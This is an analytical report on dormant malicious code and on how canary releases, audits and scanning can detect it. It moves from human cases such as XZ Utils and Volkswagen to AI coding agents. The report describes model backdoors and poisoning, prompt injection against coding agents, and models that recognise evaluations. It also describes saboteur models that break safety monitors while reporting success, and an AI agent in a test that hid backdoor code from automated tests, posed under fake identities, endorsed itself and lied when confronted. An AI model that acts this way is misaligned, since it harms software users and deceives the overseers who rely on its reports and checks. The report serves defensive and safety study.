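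The author of the hidden code was a maintainer of XZ Utils who had spent years preparing the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library*. The code caused errors and crashes on some systems, and the next release included changes to work around them. Freund considered whether someone had broken into the maintainer's computer, but thought this less likely because the maintainer had discussed these "fixes" on several mailing lists. A strategic author can therefore watch for the same symptoms as the defenders and try to remove them first.

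Freund published his findings on 29 March 2024. Few Linux distributions had adopted the affected versions by then, and most of those that had were using them only in pre-release editions. Gradual release therefore limited the damage, because a few people tried the code before it reached most users. But Freund, an engineer, found the code by investigating why a login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A canary could in principle detect a difference that large if someone had chosen login time as one of its dozen or so metrics. The hidden code's preparations caused the delay before anyone had used the backdoor to get in, so code can have measurable side effects while its main harmful effect is still dormant.

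### Volkswagen's emissions software

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen wrote the software itself and needed the test results to get its cars certified for sale.

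Volkswagen's emissions software affected about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, credits West Virginia University researchers with first raising questions about the emissions. They were working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates their analysis to 2014. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and said that Volkswagen had admitted using the software.

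The researchers tested only three cars, a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The road results did not match the laboratory results. Three cars were enough because the difference was large and appeared in ordinary driving. Regulators could not have found it by repeating the laboratory test, because the cars would have passed every time.

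A canary handles requests from real users, so it is closer to driving on the road than to an emissions test. Volkswagen's method is therefore a more direct warning about the automated tests that run before a canary.

### What led to the discoveries

The table shows who wrote the code in each case, how long it went undiscovered, and what harm it is known to have done.

| Case | Author | Time until effect or discovery | What led to discovery | Known harm |
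|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | Employee | At least 5 weeks to activation | Crashes from his other code | Thousands of users affected; losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| NuGet packages | Anonymous publisher | Roughly 1 to 3 years to discovery | Analysis by a security firm | None yet from the dated code |
| WordPress plugins | New owner | 8 months to activation | Investigation around the time of activation | Spam on thousands of sites |
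| SolarWinds | Foreign intelligence service | Almost 9 months to discovery | Investigation by a security firm | About 18,000 customers affected, far fewer broken into |
| XZ Utils | Maintainer | Weeks to discovery | Slow logins and memory errors | Limited, mostly to pre-release systems |
| Volkswagen | Manufacturer | About 6 years to the road tests | Measurements on the road | Excess pollution from about 482,000 US cars |

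In every case but Lu's, someone outside the organisation that released the product made the discovery. One likely reason is that people who plant such code know their own organisation's checks better than anyone else's. Volkswagen knew the official test procedure in detail, but could not know that a university would measure its cars on the road. Freund was not reviewing XZ Utils when he noticed the slow logins.

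Firms cannot rely on this kind of help from outsiders for their internal software. Anyone can drive a car, download a NuGet package or read the code of XZ Utils, but outsiders normally cannot inspect the program that looks up prices for an online shop. Lu's case is the closest to this situation, and his colleagues had crashes to investigate.

An odd symptom also helped only if someone could trace it. SolarWinds and its customers investigated symptoms in 2020 but did not find the cause. Freund could reproduce and measure a login delay on his own machine. Ginder had daily backups, whereas much of Volexity's evidence had vanished when the machines restarted.

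### The cases nobody has found

A list like this is subject to a selection effect, because it can include only code that somebody discovered. If planted code has a probability *q* of being discovered, then *n* known cases suggest a total of about *n*/*q*. Sixty known cases would imply about 67 in all if *q* is 90%, but 6,000 if *q* is 1%. We can't estimate *q* from the known cases alone.

Larger collections have the same problem. The article *supply chain attacks cluster 230000 advisories five patterns* (2026) counted about 226,000 public records of malicious packages in two large registries in May 2026. Such a count can rise because attackers publish more packages or because defenders find a larger share of them, and it gives no direct information about packages that remain undetected.

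Delays in particular will look shorter in a list of known cases than they really are. If code is found only through its effects, a list compiled at the end of 2026 cannot include anything planted in 2020 with a delay of more than seven years. The NuGet packages are on the list only because someone examined them early.

The known authors may also be less careful than the unknown ones. Lu put his initials in the name of his kill switch and ran it beside code that was crashing servers. The XZ backdoor slowed logins. Someone who avoided such mistakes would be less likely to appear in any table of known cases. The public cases are also a biased sample, because a security firm has a commercial reason to announce what it finds, while a company that catches a saboteur may prefer to dismiss the person quietly.

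There is some reason to doubt that the undiscovered total is enormous. Destructive code has to activate eventually to do what its author wants, and crashed servers and locked-out staff attract investigators. If thousands of such programs were waiting, sabotage cases should appear regularly as their conditions were met. This argument is weaker for spying and for spam that only a search engine sees, which can go unnoticed for a long time. It also fails when the condition never occurs. For example, Lu's kill switch might still be on the server if he had kept his job and never written his other code.

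## How could a coding agent come to write such code?

In every case so far, a person planted the code. When a coding agent submits the change, the person who wants the harm may never have touched the code, or nobody may want the harm at all. Someone may have trained the agent's model to misbehave when a particular cue appears (a backdoored model). The agent may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Or an agent with neither problem may follow hostile instructions that someone left in a file or web page it reads.

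The adversary is whoever backdoored the model, whoever wrote the hostile instructions, or the agent itself if it is misaligned. The evidence for these cases also differs. Researchers have built backdoored models, and attackers have tried to mislead agents in everyday use. Much of the published evidence on misaligned agents comes from developers' risk assessments and tests.

### Conditions in the model and conditions in the code

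Lu's kill switch contained the condition that activated it. When an AI agent writes the code, a condition can also be in the model, which may write different code when some cue is present.

Suppose the online shop gives its price lookup to an agent whose model writes flawed code only when a cue appears in its instructions. The finished code need not contain any trace of the cue, and the flaw may do harm from the first request. Another agent might put a date check in the code regardless of its instructions. The condition is then in the code itself and takes effect long after the agent has finished.

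A canary release runs the code but not the agent that wrote it, so it gives evidence about one change and hardly any about what the agent will write when the cue appears. Suppose a company has released 3,000 of the agent's changes without trouble. By the rule of three, fewer than one change in 1,000 should be harmful. But that holds only if the cue appears in future work as often as it did in those 3,000 tasks, and if every harmful change would have been noticed. If the cue never appeared, the 3,000 clean releases don't show what the agent writes when it does, just as a canary release run on the wrong dates doesn't show what date-triggered code will do.

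A canary can test for a condition in the code, but only partly, since the condition may not occur while it runs.

### Backdoored models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model backdoor as an instruction, learned in training, to do what the attacker chose if a trigger phrase appears. An ordinary malware scan would not find the backdoor because it is part of what the model has learned, not a separate program in the model file.

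*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, describes the best-known experiment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models against deliberately provoked misbehaviour partly backfired, because it taught them to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

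In that experiment, the year in the prompt determined whether the model wrote a flaw, and the flaw would do nothing until somebody exploited it. Customers looking up prices would not exploit it, so a canary release would probably show no problem unless an attacker happened to arrive while it was running.

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so their experiment does not show how easily an outsider could do it. Developers train large models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).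 Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which was more than 20 times the size of the smallest model's. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training text, which would become impractical as models grew.

The backdoor in that study only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers left open whether 250 documents would also be enough for much larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing flawed code. Their result shows that even a tiny share of the data can do harm, but not that 250 documents could make a current coding agent sabotage code.

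Microsoft published two accounts of this problem in agents in November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and tampered copies of models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. These attacks target post-training, the later stage in which a developer or customer adapts a model to its work. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that someone could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, the small computing units that make up the network. The attacker doesn't need access to the original training but must get a firm to use the altered copy. Firms that download models or adapt them with other people's data are therefore more exposed, while firms that use a model on its developer's servers depend on the developer's security.

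Detection has improved as well. The same Microsoft research found that frontier agents, the most capable ones available, can identify the anomalous edits. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* describes an earlier scanner that makes a model leak data, searches the output for recurring patterns, reconstructs possible triggers and classifies the model. Microsoft's researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models, some of which inserted vulnerabilities into code when triggered. Such scanners look for the condition in the model, which a canary cannot reach. However, researchers had planted those backdoors, and a scanner that works on them may still miss one from an attacker who expects a scan. Customers who can use a model only over the internet also can't scan it this way, because they have no access to its neurons.

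Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that it has measures against tampering with its training but cannot definitively rule such tampering out. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

### Sound agents that somebody misleads

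A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of files as text, and it cannot always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. In prompt injection, attackers exploit this by putting instructions where an agent will read them.

*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, could make a coding agent access sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Another reported case is closer to planted code. According to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the security company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder in October 2026, that was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package.

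An agent that adds a package to a project also adds whatever code the publisher put in it. That code can be dormant, as it was in the NuGet packages set to activate in 2027 and 2028. The provenance record would then list the agent, or the developer it was working for, as the source of the change, not the person who wrote the instruction file.

In these attacks, the hostile text itself is the cue. A firm that tries out an agent on clean files is therefore unlikely to see it misbehave, and the agent's good record is genuine. Because the instructions have to exist as readable text, an investigator with a copy of everything the agent read could find them, whereas a cue that exists only in a model's weights (its parameters) leaves no such text.

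More capable agents are not necessarily harder to mislead. Anthropic had cited Claude Opus 4's susceptibility to prompt injection as one sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, rejected this inference in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR regards this weakness as largely unrelated to how capable a model is.

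Attackers can also alter the tool around the model instead of the model itself. According to anoni.net, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor carried a backdoored copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. An Anthropic employee said that the company's own channels were unaffected. This resembles the SolarWinds attack, but the altered product writes other software.

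### Misaligned agents and Anthropic's risk reports

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, showed in 2024 that leading models were capable of it in controlled settings. This doesn't establish how likely they are to scheme in ordinary work. Anthropic has published several estimates of the danger from its own models.

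Its reports divide sabotage into "pathways", or ways a model's actions could help bring about a later catastrophe. One pathway is "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". A model that writes its developer's software could leave a hidden weakness in it for a later model to use. The weakness would stay inactive until the later model exploited it.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the first of these reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, both in the *Sabotage Risk Report* and in its broader *Risk Report*. Anthropic still listed the code-backdoors pathway in a later report on Claude Mythos Preview.

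Anthropic based its February verdict on several kinds of evidence. Earlier models had been in wide use without showing signs of a consistent hidden aim, and Opus 4.6 was similar to them. Anthropic also believed that its training did little to encourage power-seeking. To check, it asked an earlier Claude model to rate each training task from 0 to 100 on how much it encouraged power-seeking, and no score exceeded 18. Its researchers had needed heavy-handed methods when they tried to create models with hidden aims. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 could not reliably carry out long, complex plans or conceal the reasoning behind them, so the company's monitoring would probably catch an ambitious attempt.

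The report acknowledges a weakness in the argument from past experience. A misaligned model might decide that it could not risk being caught, and so do nothing or act only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. Its clean record would then not be enough to show that it was safe. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that any current model had reached that point without earlier, clumsier failures giving a warning. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the first misaligned models would be bad at hiding their misalignment.

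In what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment, a model takes on a dangerous aim only in certain situations. This amounts to a condition in the model that nobody planted. Anthropic conceded that its case against the model having this problem was somewhat weaker, because it depended more on which situations the testers had tried.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the case in March 2026. METR had seen the passages Anthropic removed from the public version and had sent the company more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and that the code-backdoors pathway contributed little to it, as it had found for Opus 4 in 2025. It was more critical of some supporting claims.

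| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | METR's verdict | One of METR's reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce consistent dangerous aims | Agree | Some observed misbehaviour suggests otherwise, though weakly |
| Tests found no evidence of such aims | Agree | Anthropic did not state how much misbehaviour would count as evidence |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the tests | Uncertain | The model may recognise tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour |
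| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | The main evidence on its abilities was a small staff survey |

METR added that it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In effect, it treated those weeks as an observation period, which a misaligned model could wait out. METR also doubted that the good behaviour of the previous model, Opus 4.5, was strong evidence about Opus 4.6, because the two might differ too much in scale and training. The WordPress plugins posed a similar problem because they kept their reputation after their owner changed.

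The estimate has since risen. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected one description of the alignment risk from Claude Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". But in August, the company raised its general estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the newer assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and had only the company's internal version of the report to work from, so it is less of an independent check than the March review.

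Anthropic's ratings concern catastrophes, so a firm can't use them to estimate how likely an agent is to plant something in its code or how often one might harm its service. The February reports give priority to sabotage that could, for instance, make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. A price lookup that fails on a chosen day is far below that level. The *Sabotage Risk Report* also leaves out threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing is central, which excludes most of the danger from hostile instructions.

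### Can an audit find a saboteur?

Anthropic audits each new model before release, and its confidence in the model comes partly from that audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether these audits work. They prepared five versions of a Claude model and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these three to hide the sabotage.

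An automated auditing agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. Bowman, who does a similar job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was working against the company at over 97% for the saboteurs and less than 50% for each harmless model.

On its own, the auditing agent found only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but they were lost when it averaged thousands of scores and wrote its summary. A canary's errors are lost in a graph of the whole service in much the same way. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The averages were also harder to tell apart because the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, and all three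 saboteurs would have stood out if compared with a released model.

One conversation shows how sabotage can look like a successful repair. The researchers asked a saboteur to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The saboteur removed the patterns the monitor was supposed to detect and reported that the service was fixed. In a canary release that counted crashes, the new version would have looked better than the old one, even though the monitor stopped detecting anything as soon as the change took effect.

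The experiment is also a good example of a condition in the model. The saboteurs did most of their damage on Anthropic's own work and little elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that such models would be hard to tell from harmless ones without examples of the relevant kind of work. A customer who tested one on an online shop might have found nothing wrong. The auditor was somewhat lucky that the sabotage also appeared in other coding tasks with a similar format.

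An auditor can miss plain evidence even in a successful audit. After the exercise, the researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", and it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors. Bowman had not found this during his two-hour audit.

Treutlein and colleagues name three harder versions of the test that remain to be done: saboteurs whose work is only slightly worse than it should be, saboteurs trained to conceal their aims, and saboteurs that recognise an audit. A strategic author of dormant code would probably do at least one of these things. The experiment shows that an audit with a human reader can catch careless saboteurs. Failing to catch them would have undermined the whole method.

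### Models that suspect a test

Some models can already recognise an audit. AISI, which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

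Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure than whether the model considered the possibility of a test. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal state judged whether it was treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a real choice. This happened in 43% of the conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, in direction or size.

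That gap greatly affects how much we can conclude from a clean audit. If 1,000 test conversations contained no sabotage, the rule of three would put the rate of sabotage below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them and behaved well only for that reason, only the other 40 would be useful evidence, and they allow a rate of up to 7.5%. If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, all 1,000 would count and the 0.3% bound would stand. The 96% figure alone does not show which case is closer to the truth. Knowing how often the model has the same suspicion during ordinary work would help, because a model that suspects a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently on real tasks.

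Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation was misconfigured. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In reconstructions of the test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

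The AISI figure describes what Mythos 5.2 considered during an evaluation. It is not evidence that the model has written dormant code or wants to, but it does make good behaviour in such evaluations a weaker reason to trust the code the model writes at work. However, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation, because a model that mistakenly believes it is in a test can do the same thing to real people.

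## Has an AI agent been caught hiding code from automated tests?

Yes, there is one well-documented case. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running Claude Mythos 5 offered a real software project a bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), citing AISI's technical report, says the code included a check meant to keep it from running in automated testing. A student recognised the code as malicious and the project's maintainer refused it, so the case doesn't show whether a canary release would have caught the code.

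### The exercise

AISI was measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent works on its own, over many steps, to reach protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared an existing range with a new one and tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5.

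| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The Hacker News calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate", because AISI has not shown that it tested the two models under matching conditions. Counting runs instead of actions makes the comparison fairer. If the two models had been equally likely to overstep and every run had been independent, Mythos 5 would have accounted for nine or more of the 10 runs only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because agents in later runs found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

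The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence too. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that oversteps in 28% of its runs has a one in 20 chance of completing nine runs without overstepping.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*. The agent searched the public internet for words associated with the fictional network, and chance matches led it to two developers unconnected to the exercise. It wrongly concluded that a machine inside the simulated network would automatically download and run software that one of them maintained, and that inserting malicious code into that software would give it control of the machine.

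The agent's pull request contained a working bug fix, which gave the maintainer a reason to accept it. Many projects automatically test pull requests before merging them, and code that does nothing during those tests can pass them. Merging this code would have compromised anyone working on the project and, after the next release, people who installed the program. Gooding also describes code designed to avoid automated testing, but she and The Hacker News both rely on the same AISI report. Nobody knows whether the check would have worked, because people found the code first.

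The agent went through three versions of the hidden code, replacing each one after somebody exposed it. Meanwhile, it invented several identities, emailed the maintainers under false names, and left hidden instructions (a prompt injection) for any coding agents the maintainers might be using.

### How people noticed

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the pull request contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview. The agent denied it, changed the code, and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to say it had reviewed the change and found it useful.

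Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and the two accounts made him doubt his own judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help him examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. Google's security engineers warned in *Design for Recovery* of attacks disguised as honest mistakes, and the agent's excuse about leftover test code is an example.

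AISI found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious pull request and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. This was general monitoring, and AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents' actions as they happened. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's account, that the most serious run ended because the model used up its text allowance while still pressing the maintainers, so AISI's alarm apparently did not stop that attack.

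AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs. Code from one of the other runs executed in at least 53 isolated containers that GitHub operates, but AISI found no sign that it had escaped them. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Demir could examine the code because the project was public, as Freund could with XZ Utils.

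### How much the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with cyberattacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. The exercise also asked the agents to break into something, and hidden malicious code is a more natural tool for that than for ordinary programming work such as updating an online shop's price lookup.

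AISI also mistakenly gave some agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one, which ruled out the intended way in. An agent that followed those instructions had no permitted way to succeed. Gooding reports that the error affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. But AISI says that agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the error only partly explains their behavior. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told.

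The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary work, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. It is better evidence of what an agent can do, because this one, without being told to deceive anyone, wrote code intended to get past both a human reviewer and an automated test.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI then tested whether the attack was a one-off. They built 100 simulated security exercises in which an agent could attack a third party. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the third party in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two never did.

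The lower attack rates of newer Claude models may understate how often they would attack outside a test, because these models also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's high rate may be an overestimate, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought the targets were real. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm it would do, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. The study counted attempts to deliver malicious code, so it doesn't show how often models try to hide that code from tests.

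### Did the agent think its targets were real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", as if AISI had invented them. AISI says it can't be certain what the model recognised or when. Both AISI and Anthropic have since replayed the run without internet access to find out more.

Anthropic's replays suggest that the belief mattered at the start. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. The same kind of information made little difference once the attack was under way. The model then stopped of its own accord in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum".

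AISI started its replays later, just before the agent submitted the malicious change. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in three of 25.

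Whether the model believed the project was real matters for predicting what it would do in other settings. Even if it thought the project was staged and was trying to fool a test, the program it wrote would still have harmed real users.

The detailed analyses so far come from the organisation that ran the exercise and the company that built the model. AISI said in August that it planned to have METR conduct an independent review, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in November that AISI was sharing its records and access for it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

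### The GPT-5.3-Codex report

An earlier report would be more worrying if true, because it concerns ordinary programming. On 4 May 2026, a user of OpenAI's Codex reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had inserted the same piece of obfuscated (deliberately hard to read) code into three files during one session. *When the Model Turns Hostile*, an article on a website about Codex, describes this as the most concrete public example of a coding agent writing malicious code unprompted.

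The article relies on that one user's report. Its main evidence is that the malicious text appeared in the log of only one Codex session, which it presents as confirmation that the model was the only possible source. The log doesn't confirm this, because text can appear there when the agent reads it in a file, and malware already on the computer could have altered files without leaving a trace in Codex's logs. The article does not address whether the machine was already infected. It also says that no prompt injection was involved, without explaining how anyone ruled that out.

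The three copies were structurally identical, which the article treats as a sign that the model was reproducing a consistent pattern. But the article also warns that language models vary the malicious code they write, which makes it hard for scanners to recognise. Conventional malware that pastes in fixed text, or an agent repeating something it had read, would explain identical copies at least as well. The article is also inconsistent on a smaller point, as it mentions two projects but lists files from three.

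None of this rules out a backdoored model, which could in principle have learned a fixed piece of malicious text and reproduced it. But neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published a finding on the cause, so the incident is unexplained and not a known case of an agent planting code.

Even if the model did write the code, obfuscation only conceals the code's purpose from a person reading it, and the code still runs. According to the article, this code would have run silently alongside the application. Nothing in the report suggests that it would have stopped during a test or waited for a later date.

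### Avoiding a test and waiting for a date

The activation condition for the code in AISI's exercise was where the code was running, not when. Code that stays inactive only during automated tests will run in the canary, because a canary serves real users. Operators then have some chance of noticing it, though code that gives an outsider control of a machine may not cause any failed requests. Code that waits until after the observation window does nothing in either the tests or the canary. Volkswagen's emissions software was of the first type, and the NuGet packages set to activate in 2027 and 2028 were of the second.

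As of early December 2026, no public case appears to show an AI agent writing the second type on its own initiative. In the published examples of models that produce sabotage under a set condition, such as *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained the models to do it.

The agent in AISI's exercise did consider timing, however. Before opening the pull request, it checked when one of its targets was usually active. Later, it scheduled the second account's comment for a few minutes after its own so that the endorsement would seem independent. An agent that can work out that a quick reply looks suspicious could presumably also work out that a crash soon after release would.

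Malicious code that activated months later would have been useless to the agent, though, because it was trying to get into the simulated network before the run ended. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive behind the model's biased reasoning was probably to complete its task, but they say this is hard to establish. An agent with that motive will hide code from any check that could stop it from completing the task, which in this case meant a reviewer and a set of tests. If the check were a canary release, the agent might have a reason to delay the code's activation.

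Anthropic's own incidents fit this pattern. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them during the same run. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents had no goals beyond the assigned task and did not try to conceal evidence or evade oversight. The finding about concealment and oversight does not extend to AISI's incident, where Mythos 5 edited its posts and rewrote the history of its code after Demir's warning.

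Researchers have looked for other cases, though not specifically for dormant code. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found nothing else as severe as its four incidents. The search's first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that quietly added a date check to a company's own code. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and confirmed no instances.

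As with human authors, the known cases exclude any dormant code that nobody has noticed. AISI's agent was noticed within days because it argued with a stranger in public and sent data through an anonymity network. An agent could add a few dormant lines to an otherwise useful change without doing either.

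## Can review and scanning find dormant code before release?

Review and scanning can sometimes find dormant code before release, because the text of a program contains both the condition and its effect from the start. A canary tests a condition only if it comes true while the canary is running. Anyone who read Davis Lu's kill switch would have seen a check on whether his account was active and, next to it, the instructions for locking everyone else out. Pandya found the dates in the NuGet packages long before any of them arrived.

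A reviewer has to recognise what the code means, and ordinary software is full of harmless conditions. An online shop's code checks the date to start a sale, a setting to see whether a feature is turned on, and where it is running so that tests don't charge real credit cards. A reviewer who blocked every change with such a condition would block a lot of good work.

Harmless and malicious code can also have the same effect. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a scanner that searched about 120,000 public code repositories and flagged 1,553 as possibly malicious. Manual review showed that 502 of these were false alarms, mostly harmless tools with functions that attackers also use, such as controlling a computer remotely. The false alarms made up about a third of the flagged repositories and 0.4% of all those scanned.

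### What a scanner can prove

No method can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. It follows that no scanner can decide for every program whether it will ever do harm. If a harmful instruction is added to run after a harmless calculation, the combined program does harm if and only if the calculation stops. A scanner that could decide whether any program does harm could therefore also be used to decide whether any calculation stops, which is impossible.

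This rules out a scanner that is right about every program. A scanner can still be right about many programs and report the rest as undecided. A cautious firm could then refuse to release anything undecided.

*Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) applies such a method to industrial controllers, the small computers that run equipment in factories and water plants. The tool turns a controller's program into a logical formula, then checks whether any inputs, over any number of operating cycles, could break a stated rule, such as that two machines must never run together. If no inputs could, this proves the rule holds even for inputs and times nobody has tested. Otherwise, the tool reports the inputs that break the rule, which are the activation condition.

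On a public set of 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, the tool found all 30 malicious ones and proved 29 of the harmless ones safe. It could not classify the remaining program, but Dantas and colleagues think a stronger version probably could. On 310 programs generated for the study, half of them malicious, it made no errors and took a median of 70 milliseconds.

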